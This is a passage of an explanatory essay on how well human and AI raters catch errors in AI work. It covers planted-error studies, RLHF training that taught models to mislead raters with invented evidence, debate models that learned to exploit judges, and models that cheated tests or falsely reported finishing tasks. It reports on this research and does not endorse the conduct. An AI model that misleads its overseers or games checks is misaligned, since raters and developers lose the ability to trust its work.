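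The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a score that was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad AI judgment without acting on it, but someone who has already given a sensible score has no reason to change it when the system gives a bad one. Moving towards the planted score and away from the right one is more worrying, and it happened in 17% of the revisions made after a planted error, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. Scoring the videos first may have protected the experts, although no group saw the system's scores first for comparison.

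When the researchers had not altered the system's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw those scores. Some of this gain may come from scoring the same videos twice. The "true" scores used to measure error are also open to question, because one researcher settled them after reading the system's comments. If the experts' own unaided scores are used as the standard instead, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points, while the experts' ability to spot the planted errors stays about the same.

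### Models trained to win approval

Experimenters chose the errors in both of these studies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead tested whether training a model on human approval leaves errors that remain because raters are bad at seeing them. Raters judged the model's answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The models were small even then and are far weaker than current ones, so the experiment is best read as history, but few others have matched its design.

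The researchers used two tasks:

- In the first, the model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students.
- In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

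The researchers knew the right answers because several people had worked on the questions without a time limit, and because the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

Asking people to judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes for human approval. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, raters had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and those tests were simple.

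| Training | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved more answers after every kind of training, but the models were correct hardly more often. The middle column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems don't explain the raters' extra misses. After the first kind of training, raters did worse than random guessing.

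The raters don't seem to have tried less hard. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests for them. They also earned more for correct judgments.

Training changed the model's answers in ways that made errors harder to see. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and backed it with invented or carefully selected evidence. Its programs became harder to read and had fewer of the slips that raters looked for first. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. This resembles the worst case in the earlier calculation about selected errors, in which an author replaces errors that are easy to find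 with ones that are hard to find.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-examined the code and argue that an unrealistic set-up caused much of this effect. During training on the questions, the software cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models did not receive the passages. A model that can't find the right answer, and gets no extra reward for giving it, can increase its reward only by sounding better.

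Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena preferences, but gave both the model and the reward model the full text. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had found no improvement. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little. Even then, they did not see the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so the original result may also depend on the particular model or instructions.

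Wen's group replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters also lack the time to read everything. That is a fair description of many raters, but the published article did not mention the shortened passages. A developer would also normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

The criticism is strongest for the questions, though Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the two reward models used for them. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics did not repeat that training or the experiments with human raters. So there is still good evidence that those raters accepted more wrong answers from those trained models, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on approval would produce such models. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened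 in commercial systems trained on feedback from users.

A later experiment is consistent with Wen's, though it measured something else. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%. In a marketplace setting, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Misleading language makes errors harder to catch, but these figures don't show how many errors a careful rater would have missed.

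### Raters who know less than the model

Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill, but other researchers have studied people who know too little to judge an answer. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared several models' answers to problems about digital circuits. On the seven problems where no model matched the official solution, students labelled a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments. They were asked which model had got the answer right, which may have encouraged them to pick one even when they had doubts.

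People may accept a model's wrong answer because they can't work out the right one, or because the model's explanation persuades them. Showing the same answers with and without explanations would help separate these causes. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) did this with 19 students and 40 answers to mathematics problems, although mainly to find out which AI raters could stand in for human ones.

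A stronger model may make people's judgments less accurate if it argues for the wrong answer. In a setup called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. If a strong model could choose its answer instead, it would be right more often, and people who trusted it would do better on average, though they still could not catch its errors.

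### Help from a second model

In debate, two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it when the opposing model points it out. People appoint critics for the same reason, but in debate the critic has as much knowledge as the author.

Some evidence is encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser is wrong half the time. With debate, fewer people abandoned a true belief for a false one, and their confidence corresponded better to whether they were right. But consultancy is an easy standard to beat. A stricter test is whether people do better with a debate than with no help.

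*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges' answers before and after a debate. The debates covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life, in which the judges had no expertise. Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model, played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

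People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward. With consultancy, the figure fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but people had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so the debate could have raised their score partly by making them unsure of a false belief. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. In a group that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or the consultancy result.

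Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own test gives no evidence that this was more than chance. Weighted voting among several judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

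Whether debate helps seems to depend on where the gap in knowledge comes from. In a review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues describe experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate worked better than consultancy in these experiments because a debater could supply a missing fact. In other experiments, where the judge and the debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A rater who can look up everything but can't follow the argument is closer to the second situation.

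Rhetorical tricks can also sway people who judge AI debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. The researchers applied the tricks equally to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

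The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have less effect. But a model trained to win debates would also keep the tricks that work. The effects might cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks, but Liu and colleagues gave them to only one side at a time. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026 that show both possibilities. In one, models trained to debate before a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less exploitation than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

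### Answers that somebody already knew

All these experimenters could score their raters against known answers. The detective stories came with solutions, the programs came with tests, and the researchers had planted the defects themselves. In each case, people with enough time or knowledge could find the right answer. Wen's raters had three minutes to judge answers to questions that other people had answered by reading the whole passage, and Carro's judges knew little about topics that specialists understand.

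None of these experiments tested how well people judge the work of a far more capable system when nobody knows the right answer. More time or a better-informed colleague might not help raters in that position. Researchers could come closer to testing this by recording raters' judgments of new work before anyone knows whether it is correct, such as predictions about future events or long mathematical arguments that a computer will later check. Such experiments would still cover only work that can eventually be checked.

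## Planted-error tests of automated reviewers

A rater who can't find the errors in AI work can ask another AI system to look for them. This helps only if the second system catches errors the rater would have missed, without raising too many false alarms. Researchers have tested this by repeating the journal experiments with AI reviewers. In the largest tests of 2026, the best systems caught about 70% to 80% of the planted errors.

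### Noticing what isn't there

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he made a harder one, partly by deleting information instead of changing it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

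The remaining seven were all omissions. For example, Litvak cut one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged their absence. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

An inserted mistake often contradicts something else in the paper, but to notice a deletion, the reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying the deleted parts of a document even when they had the original. But seven errors are not many, and some are debatable. For example, a study can be sound without a preregistration statement.

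### Several systems together

In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no further errors, but adding different models did. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a smaller gain from using different models. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best set-up, in which GPT-5.5 read a paper passage by passage and kept a running summary, caught 71.6% of the errors. Six models using the same method together caught 83.3%.

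If the six models had missed errors independently, together they would have caught more than 99%, given their individual rates (33% to 71.6%). So the models tend to miss the same errors, as human reviewers do. Some of the planted errors that all six missed may not have been real errors. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not to be errors.

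Pooling systems also produces more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and the 11 systems in his main comparison made 3,641, or about 364 per paper including duplicates. Nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. Systems that made more comments generally caught more planted errors, so some may have done better just by reporting flaws on weaker evidence.

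### Graded errors and clean copies

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent to have been in the models' training data. They made four copies of each paper, left one unaltered, and planted up to four errors in each of the others, at most one of each type: a misrepresented source, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general flaw, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

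The researchers tested 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check calculations. These are the shares of errors that Skepthical and GPT-5.5 caught, with GPT-5.5 following a long set of instructions:

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
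| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

Like an omission, a misrepresented source is hard to spot without knowledge from outside the paper. Skepthical always retrieved the cited work. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, could also download papers but never did in the astrophysics test. In machine learning, retrieval gave Skepthical no clear advantage, probably because the models had already learned more of the literature.

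The choice of model mattered even more. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. The gap was about as wide in machine learning (63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%). The long instructions raised Gemini's rates to 37% in astrophysics and 51% in machine learning. Two small models that other researchers had trained for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors in each field. An editor can therefore infer very little about how well a paper was checked from the fact that an AI system checked it.

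For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about the unaltered copies were clearly false. Skepthical's figures were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. These are shares of complaints, not of sound papers, so they can't be used to calculate d′. They also don't count ambiguous complaints as false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers judged these complaints with Skepthical's mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical.

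False alarms can be a much bigger problem in other work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code used to design computer chips. The reviewers rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct code.

### Telling a reviewer to check

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two freely available models caught 12.1% of the errors when he asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when he also told them to cross-check the paper's claims. The added instruction seems to have worked much like the security instruction given to programmers, although the models still missed more than three quarters of the errors.

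Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, so the low rates are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. But the reviews show how a reviewer can sound thorough without checking. Half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described those figures anyway. Papers that the conference had clearly rejected also got about 7 out of 10 from the models, compared with 3.4 from human reviewers.

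A better procedure helps a small model only to a limited extent. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to keep a log of claims and open questions as it reads and to use the log to decide what to check next. It identified 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative they tested.

### Judging whether an experiment is sound

Judging whether an experiment can support its conclusion is a different skill from spotting a wrong number. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Tampered ML* with 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a published paper. The other was the same except for an added flaw, such as tuning one method more carefully than its rival. Adding the flaw typically changed about 2% of the text.

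Models had to pick the sounder of two proposals, and got credit only if they chose correctly in both orders. Guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, but was right about 66% of the time when the researchers scored each order separately, so its answer often depended on which proposal it read first.

A rater usually sees one piece of work, without a sound version to compare it with. When the models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 scored the sound one higher 68.8% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

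The models often noticed the flaw but excused it because it was common practice or the proposal disclosed it. Some preferred the flawed version because it was more specific. On the harder pairs, two models did better when told that one proposal had a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was.

The researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which probably lowered these scores. Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been reasonable choices. The researchers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, based on a sample checked by people with graduate training in the field. These people knew that each pair contained a tampered proposal, and their job was to check the pairs, so the test provides no human score for comparison.

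### Why 71% and 29% are not comparable

GPT-5.5's 71% can't be compared directly with the 29% that *BMJ* reviewers caught on their first paper, because the papers and the errors were different. The choice of errors has a large effect even for a single model. GPT-5.5 caught 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, but 76% and 91% of the mathematical errors in the two fields that Zubeldia and colleagues studied.

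People scored the *BMJ* reviews, but AI models did most of the scoring in the newer tests. Nguyen and colleagues used the same Google model to write the errors and to decide whether a reviewer had found them. If models tend to notice the kinds of error that other models invent, AI reviewers would look better than they are. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models from different companies vote, but compared their verdicts with a person's for only one paper.

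Human reviewers also stop commenting when they have said enough, while GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers. People spend more of their reviews than AI does on novelty and other questions about the whole paper. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 conference papers, people had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those on such questions.

Comparisons of human and AI reviewers on the same material are more informative, and the AI reviewers have done well in them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw that GPT-4, a much older model, could identify. But the experiment used only one flaw. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, one system found 64% of critical flaws and the human reviewers found 31%. An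 AI reviewer may therefore catch more technical errors than a typical human reviewer, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Searching published papers for natural errors

Planted errors can also make AI reviewers look better than they are. In *RTLReviewBench*, real defects revealed weaknesses that artificial bugs did not. The alternative is to let an AI system search for natural errors and have people check what it reports.

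In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used one copy of GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradicted the text, and a second copy to try to weed out false alarms. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it also rose when the researchers looked only at the first ten pages of each paper.

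The researchers themselves checked all 316 mistakes reported in 60 papers, each of which had at least one that the system had flagged as potentially serious. They confirmed 263 (83%) and considered 86 of those serious. In one paper, an invalid step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Many of the false alarms came from software that had misread the page, for instance by dropping a square root sign.

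The researchers were checking their own system, so independent experts might have confirmed fewer of its reports. The 83% may also not apply to papers without a serious report. To estimate how much the system missed, they planted 90 errors in their own papers, and it caught 60% of them. If it found natural mistakes equally often, and 83% of its reports were right across all papers, the average paper would have 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5, mistakes. The true number could be higher, because these papers had already passed peer review, which tends to leave errors that are harder to find.

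### Whether a critic helps a human rater

A tool that finds errors improves a rater's work only if the rater can recognise which of its comments are right. Suppose a rater alone would find 30 of 100 errors, and a tool correctly points out 70 of them. If the rater accepts 80% of the correct comments and finds 30% of the errors that the tool missed, the rater finds 56 + 9 = 65 errors. A rater who can't judge the comments and accepts half of them at random finds 35 + 9 = 44, and also accepts half of the false alarms.

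OpenAI tested such a tool in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They used two kinds of bug:

- Contractors inserted subtle bugs by hand. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries.
- The natural bugs were ones ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had already noticed, so they were usually easier for people to see.

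CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. On the naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, but they reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than it did, though still more than contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its output.

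The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers of all kinds that a rater had called flawless. When it claimed to have found a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person lowered the rating substantially. Second raters without a critique lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This suggests that a critic can help people find errors that a first rater missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and nobody knew the right ratings, so a persuasive false alarm would have counted as a success.

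The models are now much stronger, but most later studies have not measured how many errors people catch. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* summarises a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for a 2025 conference, in which 27% of the reviewers who got automated feedback on their reviews revised them. Judges who did not know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative. Nguyen and colleagues put their reviewing tool online, where users gave 407 of its comments a positive vote and 283 a negative one. An AI model classified 109 of the negative votes as complaints about false alarms. Only 2.5% of the comments received any vote, and a positive vote doesn't prove that a comment was right.

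False alarms can also take up more of people's time than the tool saves. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. In the researchers' own work, more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test of the software showed that the flaw did not exist.

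## How far the human precedents carry over to AI raters

The record of reviewers and auditors suggests an argument against relying on human approval of AI work:

1. Experts miss most of the errors planted in work at their own level.
2. A rater who judges a stronger system's work knows less than its author.
3. Training a system to win approval removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss.
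4. A rater's approval is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of the medical reviewers and less clearly true of the auditors and programmers, who found around half of the errors. It is not true of Houston's forensic analysts, whose work is more standardised. A rater who compares an answer with a known figure is more like the analyst measuring blood alcohol, and a rater who judges a long argument is more like the journal reviewer.

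The second premise is true by definition if the system is better at the task, but it matters only when checking the work requires the author's knowledge. Audit managers became ineffective when they reviewed an unfamiliar industry, but auditors didn't need to understand Wirecard's business to ask a bank for the company's balance.

The third premise follows from the arithmetic of selected errors, provided that training rewards approval. The main experiment on it is disputed because of how the researchers trained the models. Developers can also reward a system for passing tests or producing proofs that a computer verifies. The errors that remain after that kind of training are the ones the tests miss, and a person may or may not notice them.

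If the premises hold, approval is weak evidence that work is good, though the work may still be good. Suppose raters approve 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Approval then lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 2% to 1.5% for a system that is right 98% of the time, and from 50% to 42% for one that is right half the time. The raters are equally poor in both cases, but the first system's approved answers are far more likely to be right. A developer therefore needs evidence other than these approvals to learn how reliable the system is.

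### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give the strongest recent version of the argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They discuss plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People would use the results to decide whether the next system is safe. The researchers argue that the results could look convincing and be badly wrong even if the agents sabotage nothing.

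They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. They accept that people make errors in such tasks too, but give five reasons why an AI system's errors would be harder to find.

The first is optimisation pressure, the third premise above. It rests mostly on reasoning about training, with some support from the disputed experiment.

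Second, AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones. As a hypothetical example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. However, a strange mistake could be easier to notice than a familiar one.

Third, similar systems tend to make the same mistakes. This has better support, since AI reviewers often missed the same planted errors. It matters most when people add up evidence. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), and a reassuring paper is half as likely to appear if the model is scheming as if it isn't. Ten independent reassuring papers lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and so count as a single paper, the chance is still 33%.

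The fourth reason is volume, for which the evidence comes from other fields. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research showing that patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito also calculates that if the work awaiting review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays an overload by only 2.6 years.

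Finally, AI systems may produce arguments that people cannot follow at all. This is a forecast for alignment research, but mathematicians already report something similar.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite failures of current models. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that people fail to notice it. The researchers say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

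*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that checking requires, though it describes the evidence for this with AI agents as still emerging. If this is right, people who have relied on AI for years would catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in the older experiments.

### When checking is easier than producing

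People can often check work they couldn't have produced, and this is the best general reply to the argument. Finding the factors of 2,021 means trying one prime after another, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 43 and 47. If most AI work were like this, the rater's more limited knowledge would hardly matter.

The multiplication is decisive because the answer contains everything needed to confirm it, which is true of few essays, medical opinions or research plans. A rater can reject a long argument after finding one bad step, but has to be satisfied with every step to approve it. Some claims take almost as much work to check as to produce. For example, to confirm that a literature review has left out nothing important, a rater has to repeat much of the search.

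The journal experiments also weaken this reply. The reviewers had the easier job of checking a study without having to design the trial or collect the data, and they still missed most of the major errors.

Software can make checking more reliable. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On three papers with published corrections, the system found all the known errors and raised no false alarms. It also found nine problems that the corrections didn't mention, including two theorems that were false as stated. The researchers knew about the papers' errors when they chose them, and they chose only papers whose proofs Lean's library could mostly express, so the system would probably do less well on a random sample.

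### Correction after approval

Science and markets manage with weak review partly because other people find errors later. Laboratories repeat each other's experiments, employees report frauds, and investors sue. Later checks will catch errors in AI output only if somebody notices the effects, can see the work, and has a reason to speak up.

Later use exposes many errors in AI work. A faulty program may crash, and a wrong prediction fails on a known date. But a patient who gets slightly worse after following bad advice may never connect the two. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects mistakes in most fields, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether". They argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

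Tips reveal more workplace frauds than any other source, and outsiders can sometimes expose AI errors in a similar way. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, quickly explained that the model had only found existing solutions he hadn't known about. Bloom could correct the claim because it was public. But most chatbot answers go to one person, and outsiders don't normally see the answers that raters approve for training.

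Even a famous result can be unavailable for outsiders to check. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

Liability is the weakest of the three. Wirecard's auditors faced fines and lawsuits, but a company that publishes a faulty AI proof mostly risks embarrassment. Naito points out that the reviewers or the organisation using the system are accountable, never the system itself, so legal pressure can work only through them.

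Later correction is also slow and incomplete in science. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Software found these errors after publication, although a reviewer could have found any of them by looking up the reference. Withdrawing a paper can also be difficult. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* says the university has no confidence in the data behind a preprint. But MIT could only ask for the paper's removal, because it understood that withdrawal requests had to come from the author.

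### Tests that auditors can't run

AI developers have a large advantage over audit firms. They can put the same question to several systems and compare the answers, whereas an auditor can't have a company repeat a year. They can also take a random sample of approved answers and pay specialists to spend days on each one.

Blind tests are also easier to run. Houston's staff had to stage a police case for every hidden test, while a developer can add hundreds of answers with known errors to its raters' queue in an afternoon. Handwriting is also unlikely to reveal to raters which answers are tests.

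Measuring how often raters catch errors is difficult because someone has to know the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of answers. One is work that a specialist can judge easily and the rater can't, which reproduces the gap in knowledge between raters and a stronger system. The other is research finished after the model's training data ended, whose outcome people know but the model doesn't. Either would let a developer measure its own raters' detection rate, which is better than using one from medical journals. That rate would still leave out errors that specialists can't detect either, and those become more important as systems overtake the specialists.

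### What a proof checker settles

The precedents should apply least in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model that it had tested on roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that most took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

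Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the basic axioms and results already proved. Its keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap, so a reader has to confirm that the finished proof doesn't use it and adds no axioms. After that, the theorem as written in Lean is about as certain as anything in mathematics, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. A reader who doubts the result then only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, rather than follow hundreds of pages of proof.

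The statement can still be wrong. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such primes. If a translator accidentally includes an assumption that nothing can satisfy, Lean will likewise accept a proof of a statement that applies to nothing.

Such mistakes are common even when people take care. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 such fixes by early October.

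A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the proof in the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed this with the simple claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have thought the original proof was sound.

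Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September the company announced a proof that solutions can break down in a finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere, because Lean hasn't checked it.

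Lean can't check whether a result is new or interesting either. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### What mathematicians have found so far

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them.

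Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that is a minimum, because people have checked only some of the rest. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to the same article.

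Two other papers failed because they relied on an argument that was withdrawn, and more may have the same weakness. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, found manuscripts that rely on other unverified manuscripts in the release. It also lists famous problems whose claimed proofs it had not independently checked. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. Its claimed proof was still unchecked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

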